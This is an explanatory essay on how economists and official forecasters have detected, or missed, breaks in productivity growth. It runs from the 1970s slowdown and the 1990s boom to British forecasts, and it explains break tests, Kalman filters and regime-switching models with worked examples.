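Hansen was partly right about investment. Field finds that the private sector's labour and capital inputs barely grew between 1929 and 1941. But Hansen was looking for inventions that needed a lot of capital, and many of the period's improvements saved capital. Railways, for example, became more productive in the 1930s while their capital stock shrank. Low investment was therefore poor evidence of slow technical progress, and a forecast that extended the depressed output of the 1930s would have greatly underestimated what the economy could produce.

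### The slowdown that official forecasters missed

The first break in productivity growth that official forecasters faced was a slowdown. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, published estimates of potential output. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, traced how the growth rate assumed in those estimates changed.

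| When the estimate applied | Assumed growth of potential output (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Until the end of 1969 | 4.0 |
| 1970 | 4.3 |
| 1974 | 4.0 |
| 1976 | 3.75 |
| 1977 | 3.5 |
| 1979 | 3.0 |

Actual output grew by an average of 2.8% a year from 1970 to 1998. CBO now estimates that potential output grew by 3.1% a year from 1974 to 1981, so the CEA got close to today's figure only towards the end of that period.

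The original assumption was reasonable, because output had grown by 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969 and economists thought that potential growth had recently picked up. A survey of other experts would not have helped. Peter Clark, who worked on the later revisions, wrote in 1979 that researchers between 1964 and 1974 had disagreed about methods but hardly at all about the estimates. The oil crisis and the recession of 1974–1975 then made it extremely difficult to tell a lower trend from a temporary slump.

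The date of the slowdown is uncertain even with hindsight. Orphanides thinks it had already begun in the late 1960s. Abramovitz and David divide their data at 1966 and find that TFP growth fell from 1.31% a year in 1948–1966 to almost nothing in 1966–1989. Many other economists, and CBO in its historical tables, put the break at 1973.

In 1973, a forecaster using a 25-year average of the kind CBO now uses would have projected TFP growth of about 1.7% a year, just before growth fell to 0.6%. But the average's slow adjustment would have helped later. By the end of 1981, an equally weighted average would have fallen to about 1.35%, and TFP growth then recovered to 1.1% a year in 1982–1990. That projection would have been about 0.25 percentage points too high, while a forecaster who had discarded the older data and projected 0.6% would have been 0.5 points too low.

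### Real-time output gaps and the inflation of the 1970s

If forecasters overestimate potential output, they also overestimate how far the economy is running below it. Orphanides, then at the Federal Reserve Board, set out to measure this error and its effect on interest rates. For each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, he collected real-time data, the figures available when policymakers made their decisions. He put these into the version of the Taylor rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993:

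interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the terms are in percent. The first 2 is the assumed neutral real interest rate, and the second is the inflation target. The output gap is negative when the economy is below potential, which lowers the recommended interest rate.

Taylor had used revised data and found that in the 1970s the Fed kept interest rates well below what his rule recommended. Orphanides used real-time data and found that the recommendations were close to what the Fed did. The main reason was that the official output gap figures exaggerated the shortfall in output, compared with later estimates, by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. Since the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, a 10-point error lowers the recommended interest rate by 5 points.

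Optimism about productivity caused only part of the error. Early figures for actual output were too low, which may explain as much as 5 points of the error in 1975. The CEA also assumed that unemployment could fall to 4% without pushing up inflation, whereas CBO's later estimate for the early 1970s was about 6%. By a rule of thumb used at the time, each extra point of unemployment meant about 3 points of lost output, so this mistake alone could make the output gap look 6 points too large.

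The Fed staff's estimates of the output gap appear to have affected policy decisions. In August 1970, with inflation still above 4%, the Fed's rate-setting committee was evenly split on whether to ease policy further. One governor pointed out that the staff forecast that output would be 5.5 to 6% below potential by the middle of 1971, which he considered unacceptable. The committee voted to ease. The staff's output forecasts were quite accurate, but their estimate of potential was much too high.

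Orphanides also used the rule to estimate how much inflation such an error could cause. Suppose output is at potential, but policymakers always believe it is 6% below. The last term of the rule then takes 3 points off the interest rate. For the real interest rate to stay at its neutral 2%, the inflation term has to add those 3 points back, which happens when inflation is 8% instead of 2%.

Policymakers were not completely misled, however. In January 1977, the CEA cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by 4 percentage points. Throughout 1976, the Fed had already kept rates about 2 points above the level the rule implied on the old figures, as it would have if it had expected the revision. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed for most of the 1970s, and Herbert Stein, who chaired the CEA under President Nixon, later admitted to mistakes of the kind Orphanides describes.

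Other economists think the gap errors were not the main cause of the inflation. Levin and Taylor (2008), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, argue that the timing of the errors does not match the rise in inflation expectations. They estimate long-run expectations from bond yields and surveys, and find that these rose fastest in 1966–1970 and 1977–1979, when the errors were not especially large, and were roughly stable in the mid-1970s, when the errors were at their worst. Levin and Taylor blame the lack of a numerical inflation target, reliance on tools such as wage and price controls, and financial regulations that made it harder to raise rates. They also blame a forecasting problem, which is that the Fed gave too much weight to projections that were often too optimistic.

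Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, argues that policymakers misunderstood inflation. They blamed unions, food shortages and oil producers, and did not believe that monetary policy was the way to stop it. Nelson accepts errors in estimating the output gap as a supplementary cause. Correcting for them makes a big difference in the American data, where the estimated response of interest rates to a 1-point rise in expected inflation is 0.67 points with revised data and 1.64 with real-time data. But in Britain the response was well below 1 point even with real-time data, so bad estimates of the gap can't explain why British policy was so weak.

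In *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited* (2008), Alan Blinder and Jeremy Rudd defend the older view that food and energy prices caused the two big jumps in inflation, in 1973–1974 and 1978–1980, and that the end of price controls added to the first. This account explains the jumps better than it explains why inflation was already a problem in 1970.

The output gap errors probably did more to prolong the inflation than to start it. By the August 1970 meeting, long-run inflation expectations had already risen from about 1% to around 4.5%, but the supposed shortfall in output still gave the Fed a reason to ease policy.

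## Testing the approach on the internet boom and the slowdown after it

Official forecasters were slow to notice that productivity growth had fallen in the 1970s, risen in the late 1990s and fallen again after 2005. The two later episodes are much better documented, because several institutions were publishing long-run productivity forecasts every year and the Fed releases transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years.

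### What forecasters expected

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts of labour productivity growth that CBO, the CEA and private economists made at the start of each year. The private figures are averages from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) follows the Fed staff's estimates of trend labour productivity growth from meeting to meeting. The table combines both sets of figures, in percent a year.

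| Year of forecast | CBO | CEA | Private forecasters | Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 (February) |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 (May) |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 (March) |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 (February) |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | about 2 (December) |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 (June) |
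| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.25–2.5 (January) |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | – |

Output per hour would rise by 13% over ten years at 1.2% annual growth, and by about a third at the boom's actual rate of nearly 3%. Most economists now date the acceleration to about 1995, but none of the published forecasts rose before 1998, and the biggest increases came in 2000.

Forecasts of output and unemployment were both too pessimistic. In November 1996, Robert Parry, the president of the San Francisco Fed, put trend output growth at 2% a year. Output then grew by more than 4% in each of the next four years. In 1996, CBO expected unemployment to rise to 6.0% the following year and stay there into the 2000s, according to CEPR (2016). Unemployment instead fell to 4.9% in 1997 and to 4.0% in 2000.

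Poor data partly misled the forecasters. The first official figures showed productivity growing 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1995 and 0.4% in the following year. Revised figures show growth rising from 1.6% to 2.5% over the same period, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). One large revision came in 1999, when government statisticians began counting software as investment. Until then they had treated most software that companies bought as a running cost, which left it out of GDP.

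Edge and her co-authors found that a simple rule reproduces the published forecasts very well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend productivity growth 11.5% of the way from its previous value to actual growth. If growth jumps from 1.2% to 2.9% and stays there, the estimate reaches only 2.0% after five years. This caution makes sense because productivity growth typically varies from year to year by about as much as the whole change in trend. By 2003, the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich could find strong evidence of separate slow- and fast-growth periods using a regime-switching model, but the boom was nearly over.

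### Greenspan's case for a break

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, suspected a break much earlier. In December 1992 he told the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, that computers had done little for productivity because companies had lacked the software to use them well. He thought this was changing. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) quotes a longer version of the argument from December 1995. Greenspan cited Paul David's work on electrification and suggested that the economy was going through the kind of technological change seen once or twice a century. The productivity figures did not show it, he said, mainly because "the data are lousy". He expected to wait five to ten years to find out whether he was right.

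Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures, so he looked for evidence elsewhere. In 1993, companies had ordered more high-tech equipment than he would have expected in such a sluggish economy. Orders and profits kept rising through 1994 and 1995. He concluded that managers expected high returns from the new technology and were getting them.

Profits were also the basis of a more precise argument:

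growth of labour cost per unit of output = growth of hourly pay − growth of labour productivity

In the mid-1990s, Greenspan inferred that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed, because profit margins were widening even though pay was rising and prices were not rising much. If hourly pay rises by 3.5% and productivity by only 0.5%, for example, the labour cost of each unit rises by 3%. Companies that raise prices by only 2% should then see their margins shrink, unless other costs fall.

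In 1996 Alan Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the figures down by type of business. The results showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses, such as partnerships, falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. Hardly anyone believed this. More likely, statisticians had overestimated how fast service prices were rising and therefore underestimated output. The Minneapolis Fed's *Improving Our Understanding of Productivity* gives another odd result from the unrevised data, that output per hour in noncorporate businesses was no higher in the late 1990s than in 1985.

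The Corrado–Slifman study was good evidence that the statistics were wrong, but not that productivity had accelerated. The study found no acceleration in the data, and an error that lowers measured growth by the same amount every year does not affect the change in growth.

The American Prospect makes a related objection that if the statistics understated productivity growth, they understated output growth too, so correcting both leaves the economy just as close to its potential. On this view, the real disagreement was over how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose. The objection is a fair criticism of the argument about services, but it applies less well to the argument about profits, because pay usually takes time to catch up with faster productivity growth. Until it does, companies' costs rise more slowly, and unemployment can fall further without pushing up inflation.

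### The dissenting view inside the Fed

By August 1996, unemployment was down to 5.1% (Tran, *How the Fed helped the US*, 1996). The Fed staff thought that inflation would start to rise if unemployment stayed below about 5.5 to 6%. A substantial minority of the FOMC wanted higher interest rates, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its main rate at 5.25%. Besides citing productivity, he argued that workers feared losing their jobs to new technology, so they were not pushing for large raises.

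Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor and later its chair, says in *Remembering Greenspan* (2026) that much of the committee and staff were convinced inflation was about to accelerate. She found Greenspan's argument hard to follow at first, but came to agree with it and tried to explain it to others.

The sceptics had reasons for doubt. In August 1992, David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, had reminded Greenspan that many people thought productivity growth had risen to 2% or more after the recession of the early 1980s, and were disappointed. Output per hour tends to jump early in a recovery because companies get more work out of their existing staff before they hire, and the jump is easy to mistake for a lasting rise in productivity growth.

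The FOMC had also heard much of Greenspan's argument before. In 1984, Paul Volcker, his predecessor, and Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, pointed to a boom in electronic equipment as a reason to expect faster productivity growth. In 1986, the Fed governor Wayne Angell complained that nobody knew how to measure productivity in services. The staff kept their estimate of trend productivity growth at about 1 to 1.5%. According to the figures available to Anderson and Kliesen in 2010, productivity grew by 1.4% a year in the 1980s, so the staff's estimate had been right.

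The Federal Reserve's transcript *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) shows that at the 13 November 1996 meeting, Greenspan's colleagues knew their data and models had problems. Parry reported that his bank's equations had predicted much more inflation than occurred, but he still worried that low unemployment would eventually push prices up. Michael Prell, the Fed's research director, said he was not highly confident in the estimate that output had grown at a 1.9% rate in the third quarter, partly because data on incomes pointed to faster growth. Stockton thought that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

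But the staff did not think that bad data were a reason to raise the productivity trend. In February 1997 they estimated that productivity had grown at a 2.5% rate in the previous quarter, and still lowered their trend estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%. In March 1998 they forecast that productivity would fall at a 2.2% annual rate in the first quarter, arguing that it had risen well above trend and was likely to move back. This would have been reasonable if their trend estimate had been right, but it was wrong, and they treated each strong figure as a sign that a weak one would follow.

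### Whether Greenspan was right for the right reasons

Greenspan recognised the acceleration before both the Fed staff and private forecasters, as Anderson and Kliesen conclude. But he had already said in March 1993, two years before the date most economists now give for the break, that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was "basically real". A forecaster who keeps expecting a boom has a good chance of eventually being right. Greenspan later described his early evidence as "only marginal and inconclusive".

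Greenspan was also lucky that inflation stayed low. Cheap imports and changes to the price index helped hold measured inflation down. At the November 1996 meeting, Prell agreed that the staff would have been forecasting a gradual rise in core inflation, which excludes food and energy, if the government had not been changing how it calculated the index. By February 1999, Greenspan had given up his argument about job insecurity. He said workers' fears had, if anything, eased since 1996, so they could not explain why pay was still not accelerating.

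The decision in 1996 did not require much confidence in a productivity boom. Greenspan was asking the FOMC to hold off on raising rates, not to cut them. The real interest rate rose to about 3% in 1997 as inflation fell, and the committee raised its target rate by a quarter of a point that March. If Greenspan had been wrong about productivity, the FOMC could probably have raised rates a few months later without much harm.

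Other forecasters can copy parts of his approach by comparing official productivity figures with profits, pay, orders and incomes, and by looking for industries where the reported numbers are implausible. These checks can reveal errors in the official data, but they are less reliable for predicting the trend. Some Fed officials used similar evidence in the 1980s, including rising profits in 1983, and expected a boom that never came.

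Studies of individual companies might have helped to tell the two decades apart. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used surveys of several hundred large companies from 1987 to 1991 to estimate that each extra dollar of computer capital produced about 81 cents of output a year, or roughly 50 cents after depreciation. They wrote up their results in 1993 and presented them at the Fed. But Anderson and Kliesen found that the FOMC very rarely discussed academic research.

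Greenspan's call was a well-informed guess, and low inflation meant he could test it with little risk. Forecasters can repeat the checks he made, but one success after a false alarm in the previous decade is not enough to show that those checks can predict breaks.

### Making computers and using them

Economists who accepted that productivity had accelerated still had to work out how long the faster growth would last. Several used growth accounting to identify its sources, dividing labour productivity growth into the contributions of IT equipment and software per hour worked, other capital per hour worked, workers' skills, and total factor productivity.

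Computers affect this calculation in two ways. Companies that use computers give their workers more equipment, which counts as capital deepening. If IT capital earns 6% of national income and its amount per hour worked grows by 15% a year, it adds 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Companies that make computers raise TFP when they get more computing power from the same labour and capital. If these companies produce 2% of the economy's output and their TFP grows by 15% a year, they add another 0.3 points.

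Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Fed economists, found in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) that labour productivity growth rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed a little under half of this rise to the use of information technology and about a quarter to the production of computers and chips. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached a similar result in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). They attributed about half of the acceleration they measured to capital deepening and most of the rest to faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Industries that made information technology accounted for roughly a third of the improvement in TFP.

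Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was more sceptical. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he compared the late 1990s with the preceding years back to 1972 and attributed about half a percentage point of the increase in productivity growth to the business cycle. He attributed most of the rest to making computers and investing in them. He argued that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90% of the economy.

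The 2001 recession tested Gordon's cyclical explanation, because productivity usually weakens when output falls. Instead, productivity kept growing. Gordon raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000, partly because of changes to the official accounts, and to 2.5% by 2003.

The studies gave forecasters a reason to be cautious about projecting the boom forward. Anderson and Kliesen quote a later account by Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh, in which the boom began with faster TFP growth in the industries that made information technology. This made computers cheaper, and other companies bought more of them. If that account is right, the gains from making computers and the gains from using them both depended on prices continuing to fall quickly, so a forecaster couldn't treat them as two separate reasons for optimism.

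After 2000 the source of growth changed again. Companies invested less, but TFP grew quickly, and more of the gains came from services. Greenspan thought that companies had neglected many inefficiencies during the investment boom and were now fixing them at little cost. Factories had reorganised in a similar way after installing electric motors. Greenspan's explanation suggests a level effect, since a company that has finished reorganising can't make the same savings again.

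### Raising the trend too late and keeping it too high

The Fed staff grew more optimistic just as the boom was ending. They raised their trend estimate to 3% in February 2000, when almost all other forecasters had lower estimates, and to 3.5% in August. By then they were arguing that faster productivity growth justified higher interest rates, because they expected it to raise spending before it raised output. The FOMC raised rates several times, including by half a point in May 2000, and a recession began in March 2001.

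In December 2001, the staff cut their estimate of trend productivity growth to about 2% for 2001 and 1.5% for 2002. This cut was also badly timed, because by September 2002 they expected productivity growth of about 5.25% over four quarters and had already begun raising their trend estimate again.

CBO's estimate peaked at 2.7% in January 2001, when it also projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years. The government ran large deficits instead. Tax cuts, new spending and two recessions caused most of the shortfall, but CBO's optimism about productivity had also raised its projections of tax revenue.

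Private forecasters' expectations for long-run productivity growth peaked at 2.6% in early 2004. Actual growth averaged about 1.5% from 2005 until the pandemic. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, later dated the slowdown to around 2004, well before the financial crisis. At the time, the crisis made the slowdown hard to see, much as the oil shock and recession had in 1974–1975. Forecasters could reasonably blame weak output on a lack of demand and expect the old trend to return.

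Expectations fell slowly, according to real-time projections that the Federal Reserve collected. In January 2012, FOMC officials still expected output to grow by 2.5% a year in the long run, and CBO expected 2.4%. By late 2014, those projections had fallen to 2.2% and 2.0%, partly because of slower labour force growth.

Unemployment was again a useful warning sign, this time of a slowdown. In 2014 it was falling faster than the Fed had forecast, even though output was growing more slowly than forecast. In InvestmentNews' *Yellen's economy echoes Arthur Burns' more than Greenspan's*, Stephen Stanley of Pierpoint Securities blamed slower productivity growth, which meant companies needed more workers to produce a given amount.

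### Britain's repeated over-forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the official forecasts for British budgets since 2010, made the same kind of mistake for longer. Christensen and Thwaites (2025), in *Trend setters*, compared its forecasts with what happened. British productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the financial crisis and by 0.5% in the decade after it. Productivity repeatedly fell short of the OBR's forecasts that growth would recover towards its old rate.

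Over a five-year budget forecast, growth of 2.2% a year raises output per hour by 11.5%, compared with 2.5% at the slower rate. Most tax revenue comes from incomes and spending, so a forecast that overstates productivity also tends to overstate how much the government can afford to spend.

The OBR made its biggest correction in November 2017, when it cut its forecast for productivity growth at the end of the forecast period by 0.6 percentage points. It cut the forecast by another 0.1 points in March 2020 because of Brexit and continued weak growth. In March 2025 it still expected productivity growth to reach about 1.25%, although the average since the pandemic had been 0.1%. It lowered the assumption again that November.

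The OBR's long run of overly optimistic forecasts suggests that its method was at fault, because random errors would have made its forecasts too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. The OBR justified its 1.25% trend as roughly halfway between the averages for the decades before and after the crisis, which gives the two decades about equal weight even though the first ended in 2007. Christensen and Thwaites calculate that putting 70% of the weight on the later decade would have given a trend of 1.0%.

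Christensen and Thwaites don't think the OBR should react to every new figure, however. Official data showed British productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, but the survey behind the figures for hours worked had a small and biased sample. They estimated from tax records and other data that productivity had risen by 1.6%. They still favoured a lower trend, because total growth since the pandemic was just as poor after the correction. The survey's latest count of people in work was about right, so correcting the earlier counts raised recent productivity growth but lowered growth further back.

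## Telling a break from noise: tests, filters and regime-switching models

Productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that forecasters can miss a change in trend for years. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) reports that US output per hour grew by an average of 2.3% a year after the Second World War, but that in 43% of quarters the annualised rate was either above 5% or below zero. The standard deviation of the quarterly rate was nearly 4 percentage points, while the trend changes of the 1970s and 1990s were only about 1.5 points.

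Econometricians use several methods to look for a small change in such noisy data. Break tests check whether the average changed at some point in a finished sample. Filters revise an estimate of the trend each time a new figure arrives. Regime-switching models give the probability that the economy is currently in a fast-growth or slow-growth period.

### Break tests

The oldest of these tests is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The forecaster picks a date and fits a model twice, once to the whole sample and once separately to the years before and after that date. Splitting the sample always improves the fit a little, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

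F = [(S − S*) / k] / [S* / (n − m)]

S is the sum of squared errors when one set of coefficients covers the whole sample, and S* is the sum when each of the two parts has its own set. There are n observations, k coefficients that may change, and m coefficients in the split model. For a simple test of average growth, k is 1 and m is 2.

Suppose that growth averages 1.4% over ten years and 2.9% over the next ten, and that the quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The F statistic is then 5. Without a break, it would exceed 4 only about 5% of the time, so a forecaster using the usual 5% threshold would conclude that average growth had changed.

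This conclusion is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the productivity figures. Economists who test for a break in 1973 usually choose that year because they already know that growth slowed after it. Donald Andrews solved this problem in 1993. His test calculates F for every plausible date and takes the largest value. The largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so the threshold for a change in a single average is about 8.7 instead of 4. An F of 5 is no longer enough, and the forecaster would need about 35 years of data, with the break in the middle, to detect the same rise in growth.

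Andrews's test also works poorly for recent breaks. Bruce Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), a set of lectures on forecasting, recommends excluding the first and last 15% of the sample from the possible break dates, because an average over a few quarters is unreliable. With US data from 1947 to 2026, this rule excludes every date since about 2014, so the test is of little use for finding a break caused by today's AI. Andrews later designed another test for the end of the sample, which compares a model's fit over the last few quarters with its fit over earlier stretches of the same length. Hansen applied it to GDP forecasts for the three years to 2011 and found no convincing sign of instability.

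Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to samples with several breaks. In the simplest version, growth in each period between breaks equals a fixed average plus noise, and the procedure chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain how a computer can do this quickly. A sample of T quarters contains at most T(T + 1)/2 possible periods, or 45,150 for 75 years of data. The computer calculates the error for each period once, then searches for the best combination.

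The forecaster also has to decide how many breaks there were. Casini and Perron recommend first testing whether there were any breaks, allowing for up to a set number, usually five, and then testing whether each additional break improves the fit enough. A test for a single break can miss two breaks if growth returns to its original rate after the second. US productivity followed almost exactly this pattern, growing quickly until the early 1970s, slowly until the mid-1990s, and then quickly again. Edge and colleagues ran a single-break test on data up to 2003. For the nonfarm business sector, a result as strong as theirs would occur about 10% of the time if there had been no break, so it was not significant at the usual 5% level. When they included farms, the probability fell to about 1%.

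Even when a test finds a break, its date can remain very uncertain. More years of data don't help much, because only the quarters close to the break help to date it. In Hansen's example, using US GDP from 1960 to 2011, the best estimate of a break in the forecasting equation is the end of 1980. A standard method gives a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, while a method designed to be more reliable for small breaks gives one from 1981 to 2011. It is also unclear whether there was a break at all. If there wasn't, the chance of such a strong test result is 0.8% according to the standard tables, but 10.6% according to a simulation suited to small samples.

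The same GDP data contain a much clearer break in volatility. The variance of the forecast errors fell by two-thirds around 1983, a drop that is highly significant according to both the standard tables and the simulation. These tests work well when a change is large compared with the noise, but the known changes in productivity growth have been small.

### How long detection takes

A simple example shows how slowly the evidence builds up. Suppose a forecaster knows that trend growth is either 1.4% or 2.9%, and that the quarterly noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The forecaster can express the probability of fast growth, p, as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each new figure then changes the log-odds by

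(1.5 / 3²) × (growth − 2.15)

where 1.5 is the difference between the two trends and 2.15 is the midpoint between them. A quarter with 5% growth adds about 0.48, and a quarter with −1% growth takes away about 0.53. If the trend really is 2.9%, the average gain is

1.5² / (2 × 3²) = 0.125 per quarter.

A forecaster who starts out 5% confident in fast growth has log-odds of −2.94, and 90% confidence means log-odds of 2.20. If the log-odds rise by 0.125 a quarter, going from 5% to 90% takes about 41 quarters, or ten years. Starting from 50%, it takes about 18 quarters.

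Even after 41 quarters of fast trend growth, there is about a one in four chance that the forecaster still considers slow growth more likely. The example assumes that the forecaster knows when the break might have happened and how big it would be, and that statisticians never revise the figures. If the noise is 4 points, close to Kahn and Rich's figure, the wait rises from 41 quarters to 73. However, unusually strong quarters tend to be followed by weak ones, which helps the forecaster by cancelling out some of the noise.

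A large break is far easier to detect. If the trend rises by 8 points instead of 1.5, the log-odds of a break grow by about 3.6 a quarter, which raises the forecaster's probability of a break from 5% to 90% in about two quarters.

Halving the noise from 3 points to 1.5 makes each quarter's data four times as informative and cuts the time needed to detect a 1.5-point rise from ten years to about two and a half. Forecasters can't make the productivity figures less noisy, but they can combine them with other data that follow the same trend.

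### A trend that drifts

Break tests assume that the trend stays constant between a few sudden changes. Many forecasters instead assume that it moves a little all the time, and estimate it with a Kalman filter, a method that engineers developed for tracking moving objects. Edge and her co-authors used two equations:

growth this year = trend this year + noise

trend this year = trend last year + change in trend

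The forecaster sees only growth. The filter estimates the trend by moving the previous estimate part of the way towards the latest figure:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (actual growth − old estimate)

The fraction λ, called the gain, depends on φ, the variance of the changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

If the trend hardly ever moves, φ and λ are close to zero, and the forecaster should mostly ignore surprises. The 11.5% annual adjustment that reproduces forecasts from the 1990s is a gain of 0.115. This implies that the typical yearly change in the trend is about one-eighth the size of the noise. With this gain, an estimate takes nearly six years to move halfway to a new trend.

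The right gain is hard to determine. Edge and colleagues based theirs on James Stock and Mark Watson's estimate for GDP, but the margins of error around such estimates are very wide. In one study the 90% confidence interval included zero, the value at which the trend never changes. A forecaster who uses a Kalman filter therefore still has to judge how quickly to update the estimated trend.

To test the filter on the 1970s, Edge and colleagues collected the productivity data available each January. The table compares the results, in percent a year, with the productivity trend the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) assumed for the whole economy.

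| Year of estimate | CEA | Filter with gain of 0.115 | Filter with gain of 0.219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1975 | – | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The CEA started lowering its estimate in 1974, but economists took about five years to recognise the full size of the slowdown. The higher gain would have produced a much lower estimate by 1975. But part of that drop came from the recession, and the estimate then rose by 0.6 points in two years. A policymaker using the higher gain would have had to decide in 1977 whether the slowdown was already over.

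Recognition took about as long in the 1990s, partly because of bad data. Statisticians first reported productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996 and had raised this to 2.5% by January 1999. The filter gives a 1997 trend of 1.0% with the data available at the time and 1.7% with revised data, so bad data accounted for 0.7 points of the error.

Slow recognition can also change how the economy responds. In Edge and colleagues' model, households and companies that immediately recognise a permanent rise in productivity growth expect to be richer in future and want to save less. Interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall. If people instead learn at the speed of the Kalman filter, they at first treat the gains as mostly temporary. Investment and employment then boom for a long time while interest rates rise only gradually, which looks more like the late 1990s. A forecaster who adds a technology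 to the baseline therefore also needs to decide how soon households and companies will recognise its effect on productivity growth.

### Switching between regimes

James Hamilton introduced his regime-switching model of economic growth in 1989 to study recessions. In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016), he presents a simple version in which growth equals an average plus noise, and the average depends on which of two regimes the economy is in. The economy switches between them at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current regime. Economists usually write these probabilities as a transition matrix.

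For US productivity, Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, estimated that fast-growth periods last 25 years on average and slow ones about 18. The expected length of a regime is 1/(1 − p) quarters, where p is the chance of staying in it for another quarter, so the matrix is approximately:

| | Slow next quarter | Fast next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Slow this quarter | 0.986 | 0.014 |
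| Fast this quarter | 0.010 | 0.990 |

Nobody observes the regime directly, so the forecaster calculates its probability in two steps. The first uses the matrix to predict the regime before the new figure arrives. If the probability of fast growth is 20% this quarter, the prediction for next quarter is

0.990 × 0.20 + 0.014 × 0.80 = 0.21.

The second step uses Bayes' rule to take account of the new figure:

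P(fast | new figure) = 0.21 × f(fast) / [0.21 × f(fast) + 0.79 × f(slow)]

Here f(fast) and f(slow) measure how likely the new figure is under each regime. With the trends and noise from the detection example, 5% growth is 1.6 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one, so the probability of the fast regime rises from 21% to 30%. If growth is −1%, the probability falls to about 14%. The forecaster repeats both steps every quarter.

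Applying the transition matrix repeatedly gives forecasts for later years. A forecaster who is certain that the economy is in the fast regime today would see a 74% chance that it will be there in ten years, and would forecast trend growth of about 2.5% for that year instead of the fast regime's 2.9%. Forecasts from a regime-switching model thus allow a boom to outlast a temporary burst without assuming that it is permanent.

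The method works very well for dating recessions, which was Hamilton's original use. Using only GDP data, it produces dates close to those the official US dating committee chooses, including in results published every quarter since 2005. But the United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, while trend productivity growth has changed only a few times, so estimates of how long a productivity regime lasts depend on very few examples.

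Economists disagree about how many times the trend in US productivity growth has changed. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, estimated a model that allowed for several breaks and found only one, in the early 1970s, when long-run growth roughly halved. On that view, the 1990s boom was a temporary departure from a slow trend, and a forecaster shouldn't have expected it to last 25 years.

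### Kahn and Rich's attempt at faster detection

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the New York Fed, tried to reduce the noise by adding other data. They argued that if workers receive a stable share of income, real pay per hour should follow the same long-run trend as output per hour. Consumption per hour worked should follow it too, because households base their spending partly on the income they expect in future. They also included hours worked, with the long-run trend removed, to help identify recessions and recoveries. Their model divides each series into three parts:

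series = common trend + common business cycle + noise specific to that series

The common trend switches between a fast and a slow regime, and the hours series affects only the estimate of the business cycle.

In the 2003 version, Kahn and Rich used data from 1947 to mid-2002. With hindsight, the results show a switch to slow growth in the early 1970s and back to fast growth in the second half of the 1990s. Productivity and hours alone did not give a decisive result. Adding pay helped most, and adding consumption also helped.

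Kahn and Rich then calculated what the model would have shown quarter by quarter. The probability of fast growth reached 63% in the third quarter of 1998 and passed 90% in early 1999, only about a quarter later than with full hindsight. But they used revised data, and they estimated the coefficients from the whole sample, including the boom.

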